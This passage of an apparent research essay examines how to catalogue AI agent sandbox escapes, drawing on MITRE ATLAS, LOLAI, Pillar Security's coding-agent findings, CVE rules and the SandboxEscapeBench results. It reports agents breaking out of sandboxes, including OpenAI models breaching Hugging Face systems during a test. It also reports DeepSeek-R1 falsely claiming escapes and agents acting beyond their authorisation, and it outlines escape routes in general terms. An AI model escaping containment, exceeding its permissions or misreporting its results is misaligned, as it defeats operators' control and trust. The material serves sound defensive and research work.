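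Short deadlines also have drawbacks. Software companies told Project Zero that they might have to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in the change partly for that reason. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

### How much detail an entry should carry

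People often argue about whether to publish an attack as though that were a single decision. A catalog entry can include some details and leave out others:

| Level of detail | What an entry on a misconfigured sandbox might contain |
|---|---|
| Class name | "misconfigured boundary" |
| Affected condition | the product and the setting that leaves the boundary open |
| Detection signal | the event that appears in the logs when an agent uses the opening |
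| Fix | the safe value for the setting |
| Working code | a script that performs the escape |

Publishing only the class name probably doesn't help attackers, and it lets organisations count and compare their incidents. The programmer's experience suggests that the risk comes from also naming the product while the flaw is unfixed. A catalog could therefore publish the class immediately and withhold the product name until the flaw is fixed.

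Operators can't check their own systems unless they know the conditions under which an escape works. No patch will fix a setting that they left open themselves, and nobody has a list of everyone who runs agents, so Swire's conditions favour publication. The measurements of disclosure don't settle this, because they all concern flaws in products. The usual disclosure deadlines are a reasonable guide for flaws in the isolation software.

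The best evidence for publishing detection signals comes from *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023). The researchers ran about 300 temporary cloud servers at a time for two years, recorded the traffic that reached them, and identified attacks on 63 newly published flaws. Rules for network monitoring tools would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic if organisations had installed each rule automatically. This figure mainly measures whether rules came out in time, because the researchers used the same kind of rules to find the attacks and would have missed any that no rule matched. They recommend including the makers of these tools in coordinated disclosure, so that rules come out before a flaw is announced or at the same time. A rule can reveal how an attack works, but defenders can install one faster than a patch and with less risk of breaking something.

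Publishing a fix also gives attackers information, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program. Withholding the fix would leave everyone exposed, so the only remedy is to install it quickly. That should be easier for an operator who builds a fresh sandbox for each task than for a company with thousands of office computers.

The case against publishing is strongest for working code. In Kenna Security's data, publishing it is associated with earlier and wider attacks, and Litvak found attackers of all kinds reusing public tools. Defenders need code for testing, but they could test many detection rules with a harmless script that produces the same log event. They would still need the real code to test whether a sandbox would stop the attack, and they could get it privately from a catalog.

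Withholding exploit code protects less if an agent can write its own from the rest of the entry. How much less depends on the agent and the escape, and Marchand and colleagues' hint experiment on AI models tests this more directly than any study of human attackers. Until there is more evidence of this kind, a public catalog should leave out working code unless that code is already easy to find elsewhere.

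## What MITRE ATLAS and LOLAI already record about AI agents

Two public catalogs already list attacks that involve AI agents. MITRE's ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, and LOLAI, a much smaller project, is modeled on LOLBAS and GTFOBins. If either covered escapes well, a new catalog might be unnecessary.

### How ATLAS extends ATT&CK

MITRE and Microsoft started ATLAS in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE says that Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several other organisations joined them in spring 2021 to release a second version under the current name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

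Like ATT&CK, ATLAS sorts techniques under tactics. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, counts 14 tactics from ATT&CK and two new ones. The first new tactic, AI Model Access, covers how much access an attacker has to a model, from sending it questions to holding a full copy. The second, AI Attack Staging, covers preparing an attack. In 2020, for example, Microsoft's red team copied one of the company's internal models by questioning it, then used the copy to find inputs that would fool the original.

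Both new tactics cover attacks on a model, so neither fits an escape well, because in an escape the model itself acts. Escapes fall under older tactics such as Privilege Escalation (gaining more rights) and Exfiltration (sending data out).

ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations and to case studies, which trace one attack through the techniques it used. MITRE's data file for the release of 27 May 2026, which *MITRE ATLAS* reproduces in part, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. CyberDefenders puts the total at about 170 with sub-techniques, and EC-Council, which certifies security staff, counts 35 mitigations. The catalog has grown quickly:

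| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

Version numbers are therefore even more important for ATLAS coverage figures than for ATT&CK ones. MITRE switched to monthly releases in 2026, so the totals have probably risen again.

### Who submits entries and how MITRE grades them

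Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study, and MITRE decides what to accept. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new procedures meant to make submission easier. The security company Trend Micro contributed a case study on a poisoned AI model in a cloud container, and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. MITRE then added 24 in the eight months between the September and May releases.

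Organisations can also report an incident without publishing it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) announced a website for such reports in September 2024. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE passes anonymised data to a group of trusted contributors. Some of what MITRE's partners know about AI incidents may therefore never appear in the public catalog.

Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their work on ATLAS up to April 2026. Most are banks, security companies and large users of technology. The list includes Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three may contribute in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the most detailed accounts of agents crossing their boundaries, and a catalog of escapes would need that experience.

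ATLAS gives each technique one of three grades, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 under the name "technique maturity":

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic or research setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

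The grades place ATLAS between ATT&CK's strict entry rule and LOLBAS's looser one. ATLAS can include a new technique early and let readers filter it out. A catalog of escapes could do the same, and would then have enough entries to be useful from the start.

A grade does not show how often attackers use a technique, however. One real attack is enough for "realized", and the technique keeps that grade even if attackers never use it again. Weighting coverage by use would require counts from another source.

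ATLAS's case studies include realistic red-team exercises, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, so CyberDefenders overstates the evidence when it describes them as real attacks on real systems. The difference matters for escapes because ATLAS's evidence on escapes comes from exercises.

### The agent techniques of 2025 and 2026

The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity, which had already published its own open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, announced the ATLAS additions in October. Some of the new techniques cover learning how an agent is set up, such as which tools it can call. Others cover planting false information in an agent's memory or changing its configuration.

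The ATLAS technique most relevant to containment is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out through its own tools. The technique closely matches an escape through a permitted channel, and MITRE later graded it "realized".

ATLAS's strengths lie mostly outside containment. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that ATLAS best covers planted instructions, attacks on the documents a model retrieves, tampering with training and the supply chain, and abuse of trust between agents. These mostly concern how hostile material reaches a model, whereas containment limits what happens afterwards.

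In February 2026 another release added an entry called Escape to Host, according to an online reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*. The same month, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. It covered four findings from security researchers, dated between 25 January and 3 February:

- Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet, and an outsider could use them to take over the agent and gain full rights inside its container.
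- A harmful add-on in a public store could run code on a user's computer.
- A flaw, now CVE-2026-25253, let a malicious link lead to commands running outside the sandbox.
- A web page with planted instructions could give an attacker lasting control of the agent.

Only the third clearly ends with an escape from a sandbox. In the first, the outsider got into the container, but MITRE's summary doesn't describe anyone getting out.

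MITRE published six days after the last of these findings, whereas ATT&CK gets a major release about every six months. That speed is useful for agents, since thousands of people may install a new product before anyone has studied it. But MITRE confusingly calls seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw" while also saying that others had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. The second statement is more useful to a defender. A technique that worked on only one product would be better recorded as a CVE entry.

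Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team wanted to find "chokepoint techniques", which attackers rely on across many attacks. If several attacks need the same step, blocking that step stops them all. The most common were planted instructions, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. This ranking may not hold for other agents, because it is based on only four findings about one product. The investigation also revealed a gap, because MITRE's mitigation for configuration changes was "Still Under Investigation".

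### What the "Escape to Host" entry contains

ATLAS's main entry on containment, *Escape to Host* (AML.T0105), covers adversaries who break out of a container or virtual machine to reach the underlying host. Most of its wording comes from an older MITRE ATT&CK entry of the same name, T1611. The ATLAS version adds an example specific to agents, in which an attacker changes an agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox.

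ATLAS's record links to T1611, the ATT&CK version of the technique, where a defender can look for help with detection. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) has four analytics for T1611. One checks for activity on the host after a container starts with unusual privileges or unusual access to the host's files.

That analytic would probably miss the example in the ATLAS entry. An attacker who changes the setting that controls where an agent's tools run doesn't need to start a suspicious container. The agent's software runs the next command on the host, as it now has permission to do. To catch this, an operator would need to log changes to the agent's configuration and set an alert for that setting. It would be safer to keep the setting where neither the agent nor anything it reads can change it.

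MITRE's OpenClaw report graded the technique "demonstrated" and listed its mitigations as still under investigation. PromptRiskDB's *Escape to Host*, a third-party copy of the record from May 2026, still listed no mitigations. Operators already know several defences that would help, including running the container inside a virtual machine and checking the settings before the agent starts, so the empty field probably reflects unfinished work more than a lack of remedies.

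In May, ATLAS's main entry on the subject listed two case studies, both exercises. One is the OpenClaw flaw. In the other, LLMSmith, researchers found 20 flaws in 11 software frameworks for building applications on language models, and showed that they could exploit these flaws in applications on the public internet. The LLMSmith summary describes running code on other people's systems but mentions no sandbox, so it is weak evidence about escapes. The OpenClaw flaw was therefore the entry's only clear example.

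MITRE's defence catalog, D3FEND, doesn't fill the gap. It connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files, processes and network traffic, which it calls artifacts. In August 2026 it listed no artifacts for AML.T0105, and MITRE was inviting readers to contribute some. It also lists none for T1611, MITRE's *Escape to Host*, or for *Machine Compromise*, a neighbouring ATLAS entry that covers attacks on agents running on a user's own computer. D3FEND therefore lacks these links for container escapes in general.

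None of these records leads to a specific rule, block or corrected setting for an agent's sandbox, whereas the LOLBAS entry on Certutil leads to eight detection rules. MITRE has started on tests, and Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, with plans to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automated attack exercises. The first scenarios send planted instructions to company chatbots, so they don't test whether a sandbox contains an agent.

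The entry probably gives attackers little help, because the definition is general and the OpenClaw flaw already had a CVE number and a public write-up when MITRE added its case study. But PromptRiskDB's copy includes a summary of how the attack worked, so MITRE could no longer withdraw that detail. An editor who is unsure about a detail should hold it back at first, since adding it later is easy.

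### LOLAI's list of products and OWASP's list of risks

LOLAI (*Living Off The Land AI*) catalogs AI agents that an attacker could misuse. In January 2026 it listed ten products: four code editors, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot Chat; five products it calls autonomous agents, including Microsoft Copilot Chat and Open Interpreter; and OpenAI's command-line tool Codex. It did not list Claude Code. LOLAI describes how attackers could use each product, what access the product has and what traces it leaves, and links these details to ATT&CK.

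LOLAI treats an agent much as LOLBAS treats Certutil, as a legitimate tool that intruders can misuse. Such misuse is a real risk, but it isn't a containment failure. An intruder who tells a coding agent to read private files may be using only the access the agent's owner gave it, with every action inside the intended boundary.

Many of the capabilities listed on LOLAI's front page, such as running commands and reading files, are things the products are meant to do. LOLBAS would normally leave out documented functions like these. LOLAI can reasonably include them, because a company may not realise that its new code editor can run commands, but these entries give an engineer little to put in a detection rule.

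Because the catalog is organised by product, an operator who runs Cursor can go straight to its entry and see what the program can reach. But a method that works on all ten products has to appear ten times, and somebody has to correct every copy when it changes. Organising by product also makes coverage hard to interpret, because a defence that handles nine of ten products may still miss the most common method on all of them.

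Product entries also go out of date quickly. Most of the methods listed for Certutil have worked since Windows Vista, but a single update may give an agent new tools or a new sandbox. LOLAI's front page gave no dates for its entries, and it is unclear whether anyone has maintained the list since January 2026. Until somebody shows that it is current, an operator should check each entry against the product's documentation.

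OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web application security risks, also has a list of risks for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a database of disclosed agent failures, groups that list with ATLAS as works that organise risks and techniques rather than events. A reader can use OWASP's list to check a design for known risks, but not to count how often agents have escaped.

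The registry assigns each incident to one or more of OWASP's risks and marks the incidents that fall outside the list. A catalog of escapes should do the same. If reviewers sorted 50 real escapes and could not place ten of them, the catalog would be missing at least one kind of escape that has already happened. That is firmer evidence of gaps than an estimate based on the overlap between two search teams, although it still excludes escapes that nobody noticed or disclosed.

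### How well ATLAS covers the four classes

ATLAS has some coverage of three of the four classes of escape:

| Class of escape | Closest ATLAS technique | What the technique leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Broken isolation software | Escape to Host | the affected product and version, which a CVE entry supplies |
| Misconfigured boundary | Escape to Host; Modify AI Agent Configuration | a setting that the operator left open and no attacker touched |
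| Permitted channel | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | uses of the channel that don't steal data |
| Trusted program outside | none in the September 2025 additions or the OpenClaw report | the whole class |

The first row is the least worrying because CVE entries already cover much of it. In the second row, ATLAS describes an attacker who changes a secure setting, but many openings exist from the day the operator installs the agent. ATLAS records one such opening, the exposed OpenClaw control pages, as a case study, but an operator would learn more from a list of settings to check.

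ATLAS covers a threat that looks similar to the trusted-program class. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* notes that ATLAS catalogs hostile content in project files that causes an agent to act. In a trusted-program escape, the agent instead influences an outside program, so screening every file before the agent reads it would not stop the escape.

### Recording an escape that has no attacker

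In ATLAS, a technique is something an adversary does. This definition works when a person uses AI as a tool. For example, ATT&CK's October 2026 release includes a campaign that MITRE describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The usual fields fit that campaign because human intruders were behind it. The fields fit less well when an agent crosses a boundary while trying to finish its task.

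In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal security test got out of their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the models' actions were unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Deepwatch, a security company, recorded the incident using ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques. It listed the "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a term analysts normally use for the activity of one group of attackers.

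Deepwatch's solution is practical and may be good enough for detection. A rule that flags an unexpected process on the host works the same way whether a criminal, a planted instruction or the agent's own plan caused it. One could argue that a technique catalog should record only the method and leave motives to investigators.

The cause matters more when choosing a mitigation. Many of the mitigations in the OpenClaw report filter hostile input or stop an agent from using its tools on untrusted data. These don't help when no one has planted hostile input. Limits on the agent's permissions and human approval of its actions would still apply, though users tend to approve almost everything. An operator who followed ATLAS's advice without knowing the cause might put most of their effort into filters that could not have prevented the escape.

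The evidence grades in ATLAS have the same problem. It reserves "realized" for techniques that a threat actor has used, so an escape that nobody told the agent to attempt would not qualify, however much damage it did. It wouldn't count as a red-team exercise either. MITRE could fix this by defining "realized" as use that had real effects outside a test, whoever or whatever was responsible.

A catalog of escapes could also add a field for what started each event, with values for a human attacker, a planted instruction and the agent's own pursuit of its task. The Agent Incident Registry already covers failures without an adversary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes a reporting format for security incidents that involve agents. It recommends recording what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it passed to other agents, and how the agents communicated. These records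 would provide evidence for the new field, and without them investigators may be unable to tell whether a planted instruction or the agent's own pursuit of its task started the event.

The May release of ATLAS has 57 case studies, none of which covers the July intrusion because it happened later. It is unclear whether a later release has added it. D3FEND's 24 August copy of Escape to Host still described only what adversaries may do.

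## How the coding-agent reports of 2026 tested what counts as an escape

The agent techniques that ATLAS added in 2025 and early 2026 did not cover escapes in which a trusted program outside the sandbox acts on what the agent wrote. In July 2026 the company Pillar Security published seven findings, most of which belong to that class. In most of the seven, the agent did not break the isolation software, and Google lowered its severity rating for two. Editors of an escape catalog would have to decide whether to include findings like these.

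### Seven findings in four products

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) opened the series on 20 July, and Pillar then published one finding a day. The findings cover Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, which all run coding agents on a developer's own computer.

| Product | Outcome | Severity | Identifier when the series began |
|---|---|---|---|
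| Cursor | fixed in version 3.0.0 | high (8.5 out of 10) | CVE-2026-48124 and a GitHub advisory |
| Cursor | fixed in version 3.0.0 | not stated | CVE number pending |
| Cursor | fixed | not stated | GitHub advisory |
| Codex | fixed in version 0.95.0 | high | CVE number pending |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | fixed | not stated | GitHub advisory |
| Antigravity (two findings) | no patch | Google lowered it | none |

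A GitHub advisory is a security notice on GitHub, where many developers keep their code, and it has its own number. A security team that searched only for CVE numbers would have found just one of the seven findings. RedGem (2026), which reposts CVE records, lists that finding's score and a publication date of 15 June, five weeks before the series. The opening post doesn't give the dates when Pillar privately reported each finding, so it is unclear how quickly the makers responded.

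The makers of the four products Pillar examined fixed five of the weaknesses it found without a shared catalog. But the makers of other coding agents must work out for themselves whether their products have the same weaknesses.

### Why Pillar and Google disagreed

Cohen and colleagues define the boundary by what the agent can affect. Their findings show that an agent which can write only inside a project folder can still affect the rest of the computer, because programs outside the sandbox trust some of those files. Developers tend to assume it can't. They concede that several of the findings were "not classic process breakouts", but argue that an agent able to shape what other programs later do "was never sandboxed in the first place". Pillar sells a product that monitors how other programs use what agents write, so it has a commercial interest in a broad definition.

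By Pillar's account, Google classed both Antigravity reports as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and labelled one a sandbox bypass. Google lowered the severity because an attack would be hard to carry out, since the attacker would first have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a code repository with planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither vulnerability. It also reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for people who use these agents.

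The dispute is therefore more about seriousness than about the label. Google's rating depends on how often an attack would succeed, but neither side's stated reasons include a figure for how often developers trust a hostile repository. Cohen and colleagues put one of the Antigravity findings in the same group as the Cursor flaw that scored 8.5, so similar problems can get very different ratings. Some of the difference may come from the scales, because a company that pays for reports doesn't necessarily rate them on the scale used for CVEs.

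The organisers of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to demonstrate unknown flaws, had already faced the same question. Their 2026 Berlin event had a category for coding agents. According to the rules, which Rashidi quotes, an entry had to exploit a flaw in the agent through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, during "a common coding agent use case". The organisers therefore treated a hostile repository as an ordinary route of attack, whereas Google treated the need for one as a reason to lower the severity. They excluded attacks that only made the model say something forbidden or that required the user to turn permissions off. Contestants broke Codex, winning $40,000, and broke Cursor twice. Several other attempts used flaws that the makers already knew about.

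### How CVE numbers a flaw

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe a voluntary international effort in which organisations called numbering authorities assign CVE numbers. Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products, but GitHub issued the number for the Cursor flaw. If no other authority fits, MITRE acts as the last resort and takes requests from both software makers and people who find flaws, according to its *Contacting the CVE Program*. NIST, the US standards institute, says people who dispute a decision can appeal to a hierarchy above the authorities.

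A CVE numbering authority first decides whether a report describes a vulnerability, then how many it describes, and then assigns a number and publishes a record for each. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes the 2024 rule that products affected by the same flaw get one number if they share the vulnerable code and should normally get separate numbers if they don't. One of Pillar's seven findings affected three products. If those products have separate code, the seven findings would get nine CVE numbers, and readers couldn't tell from the numbers that three of them refer to the same weakness.

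Design assumptions fit the system even less well. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the numbering authority for software built on the Erlang programming language, publishes a checklist for deciding what gets a number. Two of its conditions are hard to apply to an escape through a trusted program:

- The flaw must violate a security property that the product is designed to enforce. A maker could reply that its sandbox promises only to keep the agent from writing outside the project folder, and that this promise held.
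- The maker must be able to fix the flaw in the affected product itself. With these escapes, the better repair may be in another company's program.

A sandbox's maker may also acknowledge a flaw but have no fix for it. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a data leak from a sandbox made by Vercel, which told the finders it was not yet clear how to fix the leak.

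The Cursor flaw shows that CVE can handle these escapes when a maker agrees that its product should have prevented them. The flaw's CVE record lists the affected versions and the fixed version, which is what Cursor users need. But the maker of another coding agent is unlikely to look there for a warning about its own design.

Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE program, describe a draft playbook on when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE number. The working group that wrote the playbook found that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models. The Board also wanted clearer guidance on how to tell a vulnerability from a weakness.

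A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes types of mistakes, such as building a command from untrusted text. A CVE record can cite the CWE entry that fits its flaw, so researchers can count how many flaws have the same cause, even across products with no code in common.

CWE, however, classifies the mistake rather than the boundary that failed. Rashidi describes a Claude Code flaw labeled as code injection, although it was also a timing problem, because the program could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Someone searching for escapes would have to look under several labels. Planted instructions are also hard to classify. According to the CWE entry on unsafe prompts, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, a different entry may fit when the instructions come from a third party. A catalog of escapes could include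 the CWE number as one field and sort its entries by the boundary that failed.

### Research that rarely connects

Academic work on the same problems is also scattered. Rashidi sorted the 39 papers in his survey, 17 of them from 2026, into 17 groups by the mechanism each paper proposes or measures. The largest groups are escape and attack benchmarks (six papers), access control (six), isolation designs (five), and threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools (four). Eight groups contain only one paper each.

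None of the 11 papers on isolation or access control compares its defence with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so operators can't learn from them which kind stops more attacks or whether using both is worthwhile. One paper tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. None of the 11 retested its own defence against those bypasses.

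Part of the problem is that researchers lack a shared name for some mistakes. Two papers study agents that check a file or web page and then rely on that check after the content has changed. The papers on the Model Context Protocol describe tools that an agent checks once and then trusts indefinitely. Rashidi argues that these are the same mistake, but neither group of papers cites the other. A catalog that gave the mistake one name could help researchers find each other's defences.

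The survey probably overstates the isolation somewhat. So many of the papers came out in one year that some authors could not have read each other's work in time. Rashidi also assigned each paper to only one group, which hides overlap, and says his search was not exhaustive. He published the classification as a data file so that others can dispute any choice. A catalog of escapes should do the same.

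### What it takes to keep a shared list running

CVE is more than 25 years old and security teams everywhere depend on it, but it nearly stopped in April 2025 because MITRE's contract with the US government to run the program was about to lapse. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that the website would have stayed up but added no new entries after 16 April. MITRE warned of damage to national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. A day after the news broke, CISA extended the contract for 11 months, according to The Record.

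Several Board members set up a foundation to move the CVE program out of the control of the US government, which had been its only funder throughout. The European Union launched its own database in May. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the European database is built on CVE numbers, so it could not easily replace CVE.

The CVE program's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say a renegotiated contract has made the program a protected line in CISA's budget. This is hard for outsiders to confirm. In January, according to the CVE Board's minutes (2026), a member again asked to see the contract, and the program's secretariat could not provide it.

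The workload has meanwhile grown very quickly. CVE published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 for the year, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December, about twice the 2025 total. AI tools that find flaws are a major cause of the growth.

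CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) quotes Tom Alrich, a specialist who supports the plan but says it won't address the biggest problem. A large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable product identifier, so a scanner can't match them to the programs on a computer.

A catalog of escape methods would have far fewer entries than CVE, so volume is a smaller concern. It would be harder to avoid depending on one funder, or on a few volunteers as LOLBAS does. Letting anyone copy the data and continue the catalog could reduce the damage if that support ended. The catalog should also require machine-readable product identifiers from the start.

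### Where a catalog should draw the line

LOLBAS editors can decide what to list partly by checking a digital signature, which anyone can verify. There is no equivalent check for an escape, so editors must decide whose description of the boundary counts. If they accept only the maker's documentation, a maker can keep a finding out of the catalog by promising less, but they may never agree on what users expect. A workable compromise is to accept any boundary that the maker or operator stated in writing before the event, or that the product's default settings were plainly meant to enforce.

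The editors must also decide whether software has to break, whether an attacker has to be involved, and which conditions disqualify a case. Three possible rules give quite different catalogs:

| Event | Isolation software must fail | Pwn2Own's 2026 rule | Any effect outside the intended boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the host through a flaw in separate container software | included | probably excluded | included |
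| The Cursor flaw with a CVE number | excluded | probably included | included |
| OpenAI's o1 reads protected files through a misconfigured test system | excluded | excluded | included |
| A coding agent deletes an unrelated file in its own project | excluded | excluded | excluded |

Pwn2Own's rule suits a contest, where someone has to attack a target, but a catalog that used it would leave out every escape in which an agent crosses a boundary while pursuing its own task.

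A narrow rule for what counts as an escape can also make defences look better than they are. In the invented catalog of 40 escapes used earlier to compare coverage scores, only 12 entries involve broken isolation software, and the operator has a detection rule for all 12. If the catalog listed only those 12, simple coverage would rise from 75% to 100%, even though they account for just 12 of the 200 recorded uses, or 6%.

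Too broad a rule for what counts as an escape would fill the catalog with events that containment can't prevent. One study in Rashidi's survey measured how often coding agents take extra actions that nobody requested but that their permissions allow. With Claude Code, the rate rose from zero to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. The scenarios were built to measure this behavior, so ordinary work would probably produce less. But even at a tenth of that rate, an operator running 1,000 tasks a day would have about 17 such events to report. These events deserve study, but a stronger sandbox wouldn't stop them, because the agent never leaves the sandbox.

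The widest of the three rules is probably the best, provided that someone has reproduced the escape or the operator has confirmed it. The editors should exclude cases where the user deliberately switched the boundary off, because the agent then had no boundary to escape. Escapes through a setting left open by mistake should still count, especially because CVE normally leaves them out.

Each entry should describe one method and list the affected products under it, so that Pillar's finding in three products would appear once. If the makers and the finder disagree about how serious it is, the editors can record each maker's rating and the finder's objection, and publish the entry without settling the dispute.

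## How SandboxEscapeBench turns known escapes into a test

To reproduce an escape, a tester needs a sandbox with the right weakness, an agent that tries to get out, and an agreed sign that it has escaped. SandboxEscapeBench provides these for 18 documented weaknesses. AISI built the benchmark with Rahul Marchand of the University of Oxford and announced it on 23 March 2026. It does for containers roughly what Atomic Red Team does for ATT&CK, except that an AI agent carries out the attack. One of its experiments tests whether information about a weakness helps an agent escape.

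### A container inside a virtual machine

Testing for escapes is risky because a successful agent gets out of its container, so Marchand and colleagues run the container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host. An agent that breaks out reaches only the virtual machine, which is meant to have no known weaknesses. A file on the virtual machine holds a secret string, and the agent passes if it submits exactly that string.

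SandboxEscapeBench counts an escape only if the model submits a string that exactly matches the correct one, so grading requires no judgement. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, falsely claimed success in 70% of the failed runs that the researchers checked, and submitted an average of 12 wrong strings per run. A grader who relied on the model's claims would have marked many of those runs as escapes.

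The string shows that an agent got out, but not that it used the weakness in the task. During development, models found four routes that the designers had not intended. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw other than the intended one. The designers closed all four and now read transcripts of successful runs to look for more. UK AISI sees one such case as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious teams build the sandbox. Default logins are a well-known mistake, so a checklist of open settings would probably have caught the two login routes.

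The agent learns at the start that it is in a container and has to escape. Its instructions describe it as a researcher for an ethical security company, with permission to do whatever the challenge requires, but they don't name the weakness it can use to escape. In most tasks it has administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitors it. The scores therefore measure what an agent can do when no one interferes. A real operator who stopped agents at the first suspicious command might contain many that pass this test.

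### What the 18 tasks cover

Marchand and colleagues took their layout from *A container security survey* (2025) by Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, which covers more than 200 weaknesses in five layers. The benchmark has tasks in three of them:

| Layer | Tasks | Tasks based on a CVE entry | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (software that manages many containers) | 4 | 3 | |
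| Application (the program inside the container) | 0 | | depends on which program somebody installed |
| Engine and runtime (software that starts and runs containers) | 8 | 2 | |
| Host and kernel | 6 | 5 | |
| Hardware | 0 | | needs special equipment and precise timing |

The benchmark covers 60% of the layers but at most 9% of the weaknesses. The 60% overstates coverage because four tasks are enough to count a whole layer as covered, while the 9% probably understates it because one task can represent several similar weaknesses. Reports of a score on this benchmark therefore need to state which 18 tasks it refers to, just as reports of an ATT&CK score need to give the version number.

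SandboxEscapeBench uses weaknesses that differ from one another, are common in practice, and already had a published, reproducible exploit. Requiring a published exploit makes the tasks easier to build and check. It also excludes weaknesses that defenders know about but that have no published exploit code, so the benchmark favours weaknesses that may be in models' training data.

SandboxEscapeBench covers less of the four classes of escape than the layers suggest. Ten of its 18 tasks involve broken isolation software, and the other eight involve a misconfigured boundary, such as a container with more privileges than it needs. One of the ten comes close to the trusted-program class, because a program on the host has to act on something the agent left in the container. None of the 18 tests a permitted channel. A sandbox could therefore withstand every task and still fail in the way Pillar Security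 described for coding agents, or let data out through an approved service.

### How GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored

Each model tried each task five times. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and reflect how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need. The table gives the share of successful attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Claude Mythos Preview:

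| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 87% |

Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4, so human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what is hard for models. The ratings are fairly consistent. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two experts differed by more than two points on any task. Both level 4 tasks involve orchestration, which these models may handle less well than kernel flaws with well-known public exploits.

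Regrouping the same results by type of weakness gives a much clearer pattern:

| Model | Eight tasks with an open setting | Ten tasks with a CVE entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 13% |
| Mythos Preview | 98% | 74% |

Both older models almost always escaped when a setting had been left open, but rarely when they had to exploit a software flaw. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's gains came on the flaws, because the older models already escaped through open settings almost every time. These results favour a technique catalog over a longer vulnerability list, because CVE normally leaves out the settings that any capable agent can already exploit.

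The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall success rate as 49% of attempts in the main text and 52% in the full results, perhaps because the full results leave out attempts cut short by errors. The full results also list two successes at level 5, while the main text reports none. Opus 4.5 solved ten of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once, so counting tasks instead of attempts gives a higher figure. These differences don't change the conclusions much, but a reader who compared one model's share of attempts with another's share of tasks could easily see progress where there was none.

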